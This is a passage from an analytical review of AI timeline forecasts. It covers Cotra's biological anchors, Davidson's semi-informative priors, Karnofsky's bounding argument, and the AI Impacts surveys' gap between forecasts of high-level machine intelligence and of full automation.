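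Cotra also reduced the probability that $1 million would have been enough to train a transformative model in 2020, because somebody would probably have done it already. She made little or no reduction for costs in the tens of billions of dollars. This is reasonable as long as developers know what to spend the money on, but they may not if training such a model requires a new idea.

She expected these simplifications to make the model too optimistic about the next few years and too pessimistic about dates more than 50 years away. She also thought the resulting error was smaller than the uncertainty inside the model, whose estimates of training computation spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

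### Cotra's 2022 update

In 2020, Cotra estimated about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, with a median of about 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved the median to 2040 and raised the probability by 2036 to 35%. Cotra also estimated a 15% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2050.

Part of the change was that she lowered the milestone. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work in machine learning research and engineering, because better AI systems would soon follow and could automate the rest of science. She gave the example of developers who are ten years away from building an AI scientist. If AI systems made the developers' research ten times faster, the work would take only one year.

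She listed her reasons in rough order of importance, with this lower bar first, but did not say how many of the ten years it explained. Its effect would be hard to isolate because it changed other parts of the estimate. Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them. She also thought AI development was unusually easy to learn from quick feedback, so she shortened the horizon. In 2020 she had thought a transformative model would probably have to master unfamiliar skills efficiently, and that training it would therefore take a lot of compute. She no longer thought the first such models would need this ability.

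The effect of the hardware correction is easier to estimate. She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. In the worked example, correcting this moves the forecast two and a half to four years earlier. Most of the shift must therefore have come from the lower bar and her other reasons, which included expected feedback between AI profits and research spending, and faster progress on some tests than forecasters had predicted.

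The 2040 median assumes that automated AI research leads quickly to automated science and then to much faster growth, so it is not simply a better estimate of the event she had dated to 2050. If the supply of chips limits AI research more than the supply of researchers does, the step from automated AI research to automated science could take much longer than her illustration suggests.

### Karnofsky's defence: bounding the date

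Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but still found the report useful. He expected narrow systems to spread through the economy, attract money and data, and gradually become broader, until some combination of them could automate enough of science. He did not expect anyone to build transformative AI in one enormous training run. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he explained that a climate model tries to include every major influence on temperature, while Cotra's model leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter. He used Cotra's model to decide which probabilities were hard to defend.

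| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's estimate | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two thirds | One third to 90% |

He argued that by 2060 developers would be "swimming in compute". They could afford some of the largest training runs anyone had thought necessary, and would have had 40 years to solve other problems. By 2100 they could afford to repeat all the computation in animal evolution. The argument holds even if the anchors are far off, because so much computation would be available that the exact requirement hardly matters. It would fail if the main obstacle were something that more computation and decades of work could not overcome.

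The same reasoning doesn't support an upper limit on the probability of early arrival. Abundant computation in 2060 is a reason to expect transformative AI by then, but scarce computation in 2030 rules out early arrival only if the estimated requirement is about right. Karnofsky had little sympathy for a probability above 50% by 2036, but by 2025 his own estimate for AGI by that date was above 50%.

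### Algorithms improved faster than Cotra assumed

By 2026, many people who followed the subject thought the median looked too late. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander tried to find the cause. He relied on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared the assumptions of a later model by Davidson with data from Epoch AI. Cotra had been fairly close on spending and hardware prices but had left out the growing length of training runs. Her largest error was on algorithms. She had assumed that their efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, but it had improved by about 200% a year, or threefold.

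Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system halved about every 16 months. She lengthened this to two to three years because she expected slower progress on a broad task that nobody could yet measure directly. The adjustment explains only part of the error, because even a 16-month halving time is an improvement of about 1.7 times a year, well short of three.

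The rest comes from the choice of task. Progress looks slow on an old, easy problem and much faster at the frontier. Paul Christiano had found the same pattern in chess, according to figures that Alexander quoted in 2022. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer championship using about 50 times less computation than the winner. Modern hardware would have helped them far more. Software mattered much more for reaching the 2015 standard of play, because the old programs could not reach it with any realistic amount of computation.

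Later estimates of the rate vary widely:

| Source | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for requirements to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 1.3 to 1.4 times | 2 to 3 years |
| Epoch AI estimate cited in NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI* | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Epoch AI data used by Crox | 3 times | 8 months |
| Ho and colleagues (December 2025), *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | About 6 times | 5 months |

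In the worked example, changing only this rate moves the crossing from 2044 to about 2032 if the rate is threefold, or to about 2029 if it is sixfold. Crox similarly found that Davidson's model gave 2030 after he updated its inputs. These calculations assume that the gains continue at the same rate and apply equally to a transformative model, which is what Cotra had doubted.

Alexander still credited most of the recent progress to more computation. By his figures, computation was growing by a factor of 3.6 a year, slightly faster than algorithmic efficiency.

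The same figures allow a rough check on the anchors. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations. Alexander's combined growth rate of 10.7 times a year for computation and algorithms would raise that to the equivalent of about 1.5 × 10^29 operations with 2020 methods in six years. This is above the median for the lifetime anchor but below that for the short-horizon anchor, so on these figures developers have not yet used enough computation to test the short-horizon anchor. Alexander considered it refuted because AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds without being AGI. But Cotra's horizon is the wait for feedback during training, and a model trained on quick feedback may learn to do long tasks.

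### Errors in the inputs and errors in the milestone

The model's inputs include the pace of algorithmic progress, the price of hardware in 2020 and the length of training runs. Better data can correct these, and each correction makes the forecast date earlier. Cotra also entered some of the trends as fixed values, and Marius Hobbhahn, whom Alexander quotes, thought this made the model overconfident. The model allowed for vast uncertainty about the brain and evolution but very little about algorithms, and it gave less than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by the median date that Alexander considered current in 2026.

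Even if every input were corrected, the model would give only a date when training becomes affordable. It would not show whether one model is enough, whether developers would have the data to train it, or how soon growth would respond. The lower bar in Cotra's update changes the milestone, although it enters her model as a smaller network and a shorter horizon, just as a correction to an input would. Alexander described the original forecast and Crox's result of 2030 as dates for AGI. Someone could agree that enough computation becomes affordable in 2030 and still expect the tenfold rise in growth, which Cotra used to define transformative AI, to come much later or never.

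## The prior drawn from past technologies, which forecasts AGI

Cotra's forecast depends on how much computation a brain does, how efficiently machines learn and how fast chips get cheaper. Davidson, her colleague at Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast AGI using almost none of these estimates. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, which most people count as the start of AI research. Once a year this person learns how much effort has gone into AI and whether anyone has built AGI yet. Davidson asked what probability this person should give, in 2021, to AGI arriving by a given date.

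The person may know some general history, such as how often scientific fields reach their goals, and that most relevant experts think AGI is possible in principle, but not what AI systems can do, when AI researchers expect AGI, or how much computation it might take.

### What counts as AGI

Under Davidson's definition, a collection of narrow programs counts as AGI if together they match people at virtually every cognitive task. The definition doesn't require robots, because it covers only cognitive tasks. A system that can do all these tasks but costs ten times as much as human staff doesn't qualify. AGI is a capability milestone, so it could be reached before it had any effect on the economy.

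### Laplace's rule

Davidson began with a problem posed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident you should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all you know about it is that it has risen every day so far. Laplace assumed that the chance is the same each day but unknown, and that at first every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Under his rule, an event that has failed to happen N times in a row has a 1/(N + 2) chance of happening on the next attempt. This is the fraction of successes you get by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the N real failures.

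If each year of AI research is one attempt, there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66. The chance of 16 more failures, up to the end of 2036, is a product in which almost everything cancels:

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

That is about 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. (Davidson's own product has one extra factor and ends at 65/82, which makes almost no difference.)

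He rejected this result because the rule implies that when AI research began in 1956, AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. People already knew then that ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. Because the rule's starting estimate is far too optimistic, its forecast is still too optimistic after 64 years of failure.

The rule's answer also depends on how one divides time into attempts. Counting each month as an attempt, instead of each year, raises the chance of success within the first ten years from 91% to 99%.

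Starting with high odds of AGI can also produce a very low forecast if AGI might be impossible. Someone who in 1956 put 20% on impossibility and 80% on Laplace's rule would, by 2020, be more than 90% sure that AGI is impossible, because the rule made such a long run of failures very unlikely. Their chance of AGI by 2036 would then be below 2%.

### The four inputs

Davidson kept the structure of Laplace's rule but replaced its fixed assumptions with four inputs:

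- The first-trial probability is the chance that the first attempt succeeds. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Laplace's rule uses one, and a smaller number makes the estimate fall faster.
- The start date is when failures begin to count.
- The trial definition determines what counts as one attempt, such as a year of research.

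If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the chance that the next attempt succeeds is:

1 / (N + n/v)

Davidson chose v, the number of virtual successes, by asking which updates seemed reasonable. If the annual chance of success starts at 1/100 and 100 years of failure follow, the chance falls to 1/200 with one virtual success. It falls to 1/1100 with a tenth of a virtual success, which he thought was far too large a drop, and to 1/110 with ten, which he thought was too small. He preferred values between a half and one, and mostly used one.

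His central case for calendar years has a first-trial probability of 1/300 and a start date of 1956. After 64 failures the yearly chance is 1/364, and the chance of 16 more failures is:

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

This is about 96%, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%.

The 64 years of failure have little to do with this low figure. Had research begun in 2021, with the same first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of success within 16 years would still be only 5%. Almost all the pessimism comes from that first-trial probability, which implies that it would take 299 years for the chance of AGI to reach 50%. Davidson concluded that anyone who puts the chance by 2036 much below 5% on this kind of evidence must have expected from the outset that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

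The start date matters only when the first-trial probability is high:

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, counting from 1956 | AGI by 2036, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% | 19% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 4% | 5% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Davidson included 2000 as a start date because around then $1 billion could first buy as much computing power as he assumed a brain has. He also considered 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work. If every year since then counted equally, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be only about 0.2%. But technology advanced far more slowly in ancient times, so he gave those years less weight. The whole period before 1956 then counted as 139 to 220 modern years, and the central figure fell only from 4% to about 3%.

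### Where 1/300 comes from

Davidson estimated the first-trial probability from four reference classes, which are groups of past or possible developments that resemble AGI in some way.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative he found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 if conservative, 1/50 if optimistic | Most |
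| High-impact technology that a field was trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more aggressively below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Technology that transforms work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the top row he listed 11 scientific and technological successes, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out projects that failed, so for his conservative estimate he assumed only a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which corresponds to 1/300.

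The row on technologies under development in 2020 is a check against absurd results. Davidson assumed that scientists were then trying to build about ten transformative technologies. If the method gave each a high chance of success, it would predict that many of them would arrive within a decade, which he did not expect.

The row on transformative technology uses an assumption about impact to forecast a capability. Davidson assumed that history contains two transformative developments, and that the chance of another in any year is proportional to how much technology advances that year. AGI is only one of the things that could transform society, so its yearly chance should be lower than the chance that some transformative development occurs. This inequality, the same as in the train example, applies only if AGI would be transformative. Davidson acknowledged that very few past developments,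 and possibly none, had an impact comparable to AGI's. His central figure of 1/300 is well below the limit of 1/130, so this class does not determine it. But the top of his preferred range, 1/100, is above the limit.

He considered all four arguments "fairly weak" and combined them by judgement rather than a formula. He thought someone else could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three in either direction, perhaps more.

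### Counting researchers and computation instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI should probably count for more than a year in which a few dozen do. Davidson therefore also tried defining an attempt as a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years ever spent on AI. He used percentages because he was unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort required. Under this definition, a field that grows at a steady percentage rate makes the same number of attempts every year, and a faster-growing field makes more.

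He took 4.3% a year as typical growth for a research field, from the growth of American research between 1930 and 2014. For AI he used 11%, from the growth in peer-reviewed papers over the previous 20 years. Each year of AI research then counts as about two and a half ordinary years. The 64 years of failure become about 159, and the next 16 years become about 40. With one virtual success, the chance of success is the number of new attempts divided by the sum of the virtual failures, the past failures and the new attempts:

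40 / (299 + 159 + 40) ≈ 8%

Faster growth increases both the failures and the new attempts. But the 299 virtual failures stay the same, so the estimate doubles from the 4% based on calendar years to 8%.

Davidson also tried defining an attempt as a 1% increase in the most computation anyone had used to develop one AI system. He expected that between 2020 and 2036 the price of computation would fall a hundredfold and spending on the largest training run would rise from under $5 million to between $100 million and $100 billion. The largest run would then use about 2,000 to 2 million times as much computation as the largest in 2020, so the period would include many attempts.

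He initially set the first-trial probability for these attempts by assuming that doubling all past research effort is worth about five doublings of computation. This gave about 10% by 2036. He then added rules that use biological estimates, some borrowed from Cotra, and the central figure rose to 15%. Most of the increase came from giving half the weight to a much later start date. Under those rules, failures count only once a training run has used as much computation as a brain does in two weeks. GPT-3 had used only about 300 times that amount, so there were few failures to count.

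### Weighting the rules

Davidson gave each of these definitions a starting weight and set some weight aside for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then used Bayes' rule to adjust the weights for the fact that AGI had not arrived by 2020. If one definition had given a 50% chance of no AGI by 2020 and another only 25%, the first's weight would double relative to the second's.

Davidson summarised his low, central and high cases as follows:

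| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for a calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on a late start date | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

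The full calculation gives a central result of 7.5%. As a rough check, giving 30% weight to each of 4%, 8% and 15%, and the remaining 10% weight to zero, yields about 8%.

The probability rises by only 12 percentage points between 2036 and 2100, though that period is four times as long as the one before it. The rise is small partly because each further failure lowers the estimate. Davidson also assumed that after 2036 the number of AI researchers would grow only at the typical 4.3% a year and that spending on the largest training run would stop rising.

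The low case combines several cautious choices and the high case combines several bold ones, so Davidson considered both quite extreme. He set the weights by intuition.

### Whether research is a series of trials

Under this method, each attempt has the same unknown chance of success, as if researchers were repeatedly rolling a die without knowing how many sides it has. But real research builds on earlier work, so AGI was more likely to arrive in 1970 than in 1957. When each calendar year counts as one attempt, the method implies the opposite.

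Davidson's main reply was to test models in which AGI requires several independent achievements. These models make success in the early years much less likely. Because he kept the chance of success within the first 100 years at 25%, the probability removed from the early years moved to later ones. The chance by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two required achievements and to 6.9% with 100. Models in which the steps must come in a fixed order gave similar results. He argued that the results depend mainly on the inputs, and that another reasonable model with similar inputs would change the 2036 figure by less than a factor of two, though he admitted that this argument was "not water-tight".

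Davidson's result holds only if the forecaster has no idea how many achievements are still missing. In an appendix, he gave each achievement Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2 and assumed that a known number remained after 64 years. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 20% if one remains, 4% if two remain, and 0.8% if three remain. A forecaster who can name three unsolved and unrelated problems therefore gets a far lower probability than one who knows only that AGI does not exist yet. Davidson left this calculation out of his main forecast because it requires a judgement about the state of AI research, which his method excludes.

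The objection came up again in the LessWrong discussion of Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a visual guide to the report, where a reader criticised the use of trials with a constant chance of success. The guide's author answered that people commonly use Laplace's rule for events that have never happened. The author had more sympathy with the complaint about a constant chance, but pointed out that Davidson had relaxed this assumption and that the first-trial probability has the most influence on the forecast. This reply is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it makes the forecast depend even more heavily on the four reference classes.

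### What the reviewers objected to

The economist Robin Hanson thought the method left out too many important details. He was more comfortable using such a simple model to estimate a median date than to estimate the chance of early success, where errors in the distribution's shape matter most. Davidson's headline figure, an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, is the kind of estimate Hanson trusted less, since Davidson's median date is after 2100. In *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020), Hanson also complained that readers of papers like Davidson's have to dig for key assumptions scattered through the text.

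The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser objected to the precision of the result, which was 7.3% in the version they read. They thought a wider range was appropriate because the inputs were so vague and subjective. They also raised the possibility that no exact probability is justified.

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern called the report the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI would arrive, but said he wouldn't bet money on its conclusions. He thought it needed more analysis of how the chances would change after each breakthrough, or if a government turned against AI research. He also objected to merging several probability estimates into one, because this hides how little confidence anyone should have in them.

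In reply, Davidson used a small example to show that merging estimates can change a decision. Suppose that investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Four of five equally credible estimates imply that AGI is far away, and the fifth implies that it is near. Averaged over the five estimates, investing is worth 0.6, which is less than 1, so merging them favors not investing. But someone who wants to limit their worst possible regret would invest, because they could lose at most 1 by investing and as much as 2 by not investing. Davidson said he had merged the estimates to start with the simplest version of the analysis.

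A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum later described all three reviews as strongly negative. Davidson disagreed about Halpern's review and the one by Hájek and Strasser. He pointed out that they criticised the precision of his numbers and the use of a single probability, but did not argue that his estimate was too high or too low. Halpern had written that if the goal was a single estimate, Davidson's was probably as reasonable as any other.

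### Why the milestone hardly affects the number

In another appendix, Davidson asked whether he would have reached a similar forecast for a different milestone, such as a chess program at grandmaster level or superintelligent AI. The milestone can affect the forecast only through the inputs, mainly the first-trial probability and the weight on impossibility. A large change of milestone would change the reference classes, since a chess program, for example, would not belong among technologies that transform society. But Davidson conceded that his judgements "may not be sensitive to minor changes in the milestone".

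In the calendar-year case, the uncertainty about AGI is much larger than the difference between AGI and a somewhat stricter milestone. If the stricter milestone had a first-trial probability of 1/400 instead of AGI's 1/300, its chance by 2036 would be 3.3% instead of 4.2%. Davidson allowed that reasonable people could differ from his first-trial probability for AGI by a factor of three in either direction, which gives a range of 1.6% to 8.9%.

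High-level machine intelligence and transformative AI would fit the same reference classes about as well as AGI does. All three are ambitious goals with a large expected impact, and AI researchers are working towards them. The milestones differ in which abilities a system still lacks and how quickly its use would change the economy. Davidson's method excludes evidence about those abilities and doesn't model the economic effects.

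Davidson's numbers are therefore easy to move from one milestone to another, as Karnofsky did in his table. Epoch AI's guide describes the report as a forecast of AGI, but the guide's table of results gives the probability of "TAI" (transformative AI) as about 6% before 2030, 11% before 2050 and 20% before 2100. Neither Karnofsky nor Epoch AI adjusted the numbers for the different milestone. The method gives little reason to think they should have, because it is too coarse to distinguish AGI from transformative AI. For the same reason, a match between Davidson's figure for AGI and someone else's for transformative AI would be no evidence that one leads to the other.

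### A prior and a forecast that uses all the evidence

Davidson reached the 8%, which he called his "all-things-considered judgment", by considering only the different rules and inputs within his method. It is a starting point, and he described how other evidence should change it.

AI systems in 2021 were still far from AGI, which should lower the probability for the next few years. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2025, the report's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6%. Economic history could raise or lower the estimate. The American economy's steady growth over 150 years counts against a sudden change, while models of world output over much longer periods predict an acceleration this century.

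Surveys of AI researchers and Cotra's model both gave higher probabilities than Davidson's, and he advised readers to move towards each as far as they trusted it. He described Cotra's probabilities for the coming decades as "slightly higher" than his own and called them probabilities of AGI, although her milestone was transformative AI. "Slightly higher" is fair for 2036, when her figure was about 15% and his was 8%, but the gap is much wider by 2100, when the figures are about 80% and 20%.

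The difference in milestones can explain little of that gap, since adjusting for it moved Cotra's forecast by only a few years. The reports differed far more in the evidence they used. Most of Davidson's rules don't include an estimate of when developers could afford enough computation, and he warned that his method is poorly suited to representing any belief that AGI will almost certainly arrive by some point.

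A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 80% is odds of 4 to 1. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts from Davidson's prior and ends at Cotra's figure must think that the additional evidence favours AGI by 2100 by a factor of 16. Someone who finds her anchors unconvincing and doesn't trust the surveys has no reason to move far from 20%. These two people could disagree by 60 percentage points even if they mean the same thing by AGI.

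## The survey of AI researchers, which asked about high-level machine intelligence

The AI researcher survey in the first row of Karnofsky's table is one possible reason to move away from Davidson's prior. The survey asked in two ways when machines would outperform people at everything, and the two sets of answers were 77 years apart. The percentages in the table come from the set with the earlier dates.

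### Who answered, and what they forecast

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the leading venues for machine learning. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 (21%) responded in May and June 2016. Open Philanthropy helped fund the survey. The invitation offered payment and did not mention the topic, so that people with strong views about the future of AI would not be especially likely to take part. Respondents had fewer citations and less experience on average than researchers who didn't reply, but neither factor predicted when someone expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

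Most respondents forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A smaller group forecast the full automation of labour, "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation is fully automatable once people could build machines that do it better than human workers and at lower cost. This group first estimated when particular jobs, including truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher, would become fully automatable, and then when all jobs would.

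Grace and colleagues listed the occupation questions as one of several ways to elicit a forecast of HLMI, and did not intend full automation as a separate event. AI Impacts (2022), the Berkeley research group that runs the surveys, labelled these questions "HLMI via jobs" in the questionnaire for a later round.

Each question also came in two forms. Under "fixed probabilities", people gave the number of years until the chance of the event reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Under "fixed years", they gave the chance that it would happen within certain numbers of years. Either way, each person supplied three points on a curve of probability against time. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's points and then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. If one person gave a 90% chance by 2061 and another gave 10%, the average for that year would be 50%,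 even though neither person gave that figure.

The average curve for HLMI reached 10% after 9 years (2025) and 50% after 45 years (2061). The curve for full automation reached 10% after 20 years (2036) and 50% after 122 years (2138).

### Why the gap is strange

Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. HLMI should therefore bring full automation, or very nearly. The probability of full automation by any date should be at least as high as the probability of HLMI, but the respondents gave full automation a lower probability and expected HLMI to arrive 77 years before it.

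Different people answered the two questions, so no individual had to give inconsistent answers to produce this result. But the designers assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views about AI, and the questions themselves must account for most of the gap. This effect is larger than the survey's difference between regions. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those from North America expected it in 74. The same groups expected full automation in 104 and 169 years, respectively.

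Cotra pointed out another oddity, in a passage that Karnofsky quotes in a footnote to *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*. The median date for automating AI research was about 2104, more than 40 years after the median for HLMI, although HLMI includes AI research. She treated this as a separate inconsistency, but it is probably the same one. "AI researcher" was one of the jobs in the occupation questions, so the people who gave the late date had also answered in terms of jobs.

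The statistical processing did not create the gap. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the individual answers from a 2023 repeat of the survey. The medians were as follows.

| Question | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
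| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

The gap appears in the answers to both forms of the question, before any curve fitting. Adamczewski also found that gamma curves fit some people's answers very badly, because a gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters and can't always pass through three points. Using more flexible curves barely changed the averages.

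### Proposed explanations

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They said they did not know what caused the gap, but offered several possibilities.

Only the HLMI question included the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents who expected a war or some other disaster to interrupt research might have given later dates for full automation. This could explain part of the gap but probably not most of it. Adamczewski calculated, using the original method, that the 2023 curve for full automation reached only 20% by 2051, when the HLMI curve had already passed 50%. Even if a disruption would rule out full automation, respondents would have to consider a disruption by 2051 about 60% likely to bring 50% down to 20%.

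A more promising explanation is that thinking about specific jobs changed how respondents approached the question. In 2023, those in the occupation group also named a job that they expected to be among the last to become automatable, most often in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences, healthcare and management. With that job in mind, they had to forecast when all jobs would be automatable, which can't happen before that job is. Respondents who read "every task" without any examples may have just imagined a very capable machine. AI Impacts concluded in its notes on the first survey, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, that asking about specific jobs "massively changes" the forecasts.

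Respondents may also have read the questions differently from what the designers intended. They may have thought of jobs, but not tasks, as involving physical work, which would make robotics a bigger obstacle. Or they may have forecast when employers would replace their staff. The 2023 wording of both questions told them to "think feasibility, not adoption", but this is easy to overlook. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, makes this mistake when it describes full automation as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". The answers don't show how many respondents read the question that way, but if many did, they were forecasting something closer to an impact milestone, and part of the gap would be their allowance for slow adoption.

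According to AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh ran a survey in early 2017 that asked when a computer might do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median AI expert gave 2061 for a 50% chance. This question was also about professions, and the survey also covered the automation of various occupations, yet the answer was far earlier than 2138. The answers may differ because Walsh asked about most jobs rather than all of them, which again suggests that people in the occupation group were thinking about the last few jobs to be automated.

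Walsh's milestone is also far easier than HLMI. But the median answer to the fixed-probabilities form of the HLMI question was 2057, slightly earlier than Walsh's date for the easier milestone. Grace and colleagues took the close match in 2017 as a sign that their result was robust, calling the two questions "almost identical". The match could equally mean that respondents paid little attention to how demanding the definition was.

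### The curve that Karnofsky cited

The three percentages in Karnofsky's survey row are points on the HLMI curve. The 50% by 2060 comes from rounding the median year, 2061. A straight line between the two published points, 10% in 2025 and 50% in 2061, gives about 22% for 2036, close to his 20%. The 70% comes from further along the plotted curve.

The same exercise for full automation gives a very different row:

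| Milestone | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, as Karnofsky read it | About 20% | About 50% | About 70% |
| Full automation of labour | 10% | About 20% | About 35% |

The 10% is a published figure. The other two are rough estimates from a straight line between 10% in 2036 and 50% in 2138, though the true value for 2100 must be below 50%. With these numbers, the survey would have been closer to Davidson's prior than to Cotra's biological anchors forecast in both 2060 and 2100. The survey's match with Cotra's forecast, the closest agreement in Karnofsky's table, depends on which group of respondents Karnofsky cited.

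Karnofsky's table mentions the other result without dates, but the footnote quoting Cotra in his earlier post includes both 2061 and 2138. In that post he took the gap between them to mean that the researchers "simply weren't thinking very hard about the questions", and he judged the survey consistent with his own probabilities "though potentially not very informative".

This verdict on the survey is reasonable, but it doesn't justify choosing one curve over the other. If the respondents weren't thinking hard, the HLMI dates are as doubtful as the later ones, and maybe more so, since the group asked about occupations had at least considered some concrete cases before answering. Karnofsky also reasoned that machines able to do every task could presumably do the ones that advance science and technology, and so would qualify as PASTA. But machines able to do every job could do scientists' jobs,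 so by this argument full automation would also qualify.

In 2016, 39% of respondents said they had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about when HLMI or something similar would arrive, and 33% said "a little" or "very little". Even those who had thought about it a lot had to answer quickly, because the whole questionnaire took about 12 minutes.

There are better arguments for the HLMI curve. More people answered that question, although a larger sample doesn't correct a misleading question. The 2023 survey also provides a partial check, because respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach that level in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years the survey gave for HLMI, and far from the 93 years for full automation. But both milestones require even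 the slowest area to reach human level, which would take longer than the median area.

Karnofsky's choice to cite HLMI was common. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, of which seven gave a date for HLMI or full automation. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Grace, one of the people who ran the survey, had also led with the HLMI date in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), and admitted to "biasedly" leaving out the answers on full automation.

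Adamczewski recommends combining the two questions because he considers them different ways of asking the same thing. He gave them equal weight and used the median of individual curves instead of the mean. For the 2023 survey, this produces a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He was only moderately confident that combining the questions was an improvement. It makes sense if each wording biases answers in a different direction, but it makes the estimate worse if one group misunderstood its question.

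### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 with nearly the same questions. The 2022 round went to researchers who had published at the same two conferences. The 2023 round, in October, added four more venues and drew 2,778 responses, of which 1,714 covered HLMI and 774 covered full automation. The journal version of the 2023 paper (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the results of all three rounds. Small changes in the analysis moved the 2016 survey's date for full automation from 2138 to 2136.

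| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in the 14 months that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Over the same two periods, the forecast date for full automation moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier. The venues added to the survey probably didn't cause the changes in 2023, because respondents from the original two conferences gave similar answers to the others.

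The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation persisted through seven years of rapid progress in AI. Measured in years, it was slightly smaller in 2023 than in 2016, but respondents also expected both events sooner, so it grew relative to the wait for HLMI. In 2016 they expected to wait about 2.7 times as long for full automation as for HLMI, and in 2023 about 3.9 times as long.

Answers also still differed depending on whether the question fixed the years or the probabilities. In 2023, the 50% date for HLMI was 34 years away when respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and 17 years away when they gave years for fixed probabilities. The published date of 2047 is a compromise between the two.

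These are still the most recent figures of their kind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from April 2026, lists the 2023 round as the latest large survey of experts. The journal version appeared in October 2025, but the 2047 and 2116 forecasts reflect opinions from 2023.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is a more recent but much smaller study, based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Most expected AI systems to get better at coding and mathematics and eventually to develop AI themselves, but they disagreed about when. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. The interviews did not repeat either of the survey's questions, so they can't show whether the gap between the answers to those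 questions has changed since 2023.

### What agreement with the survey is worth

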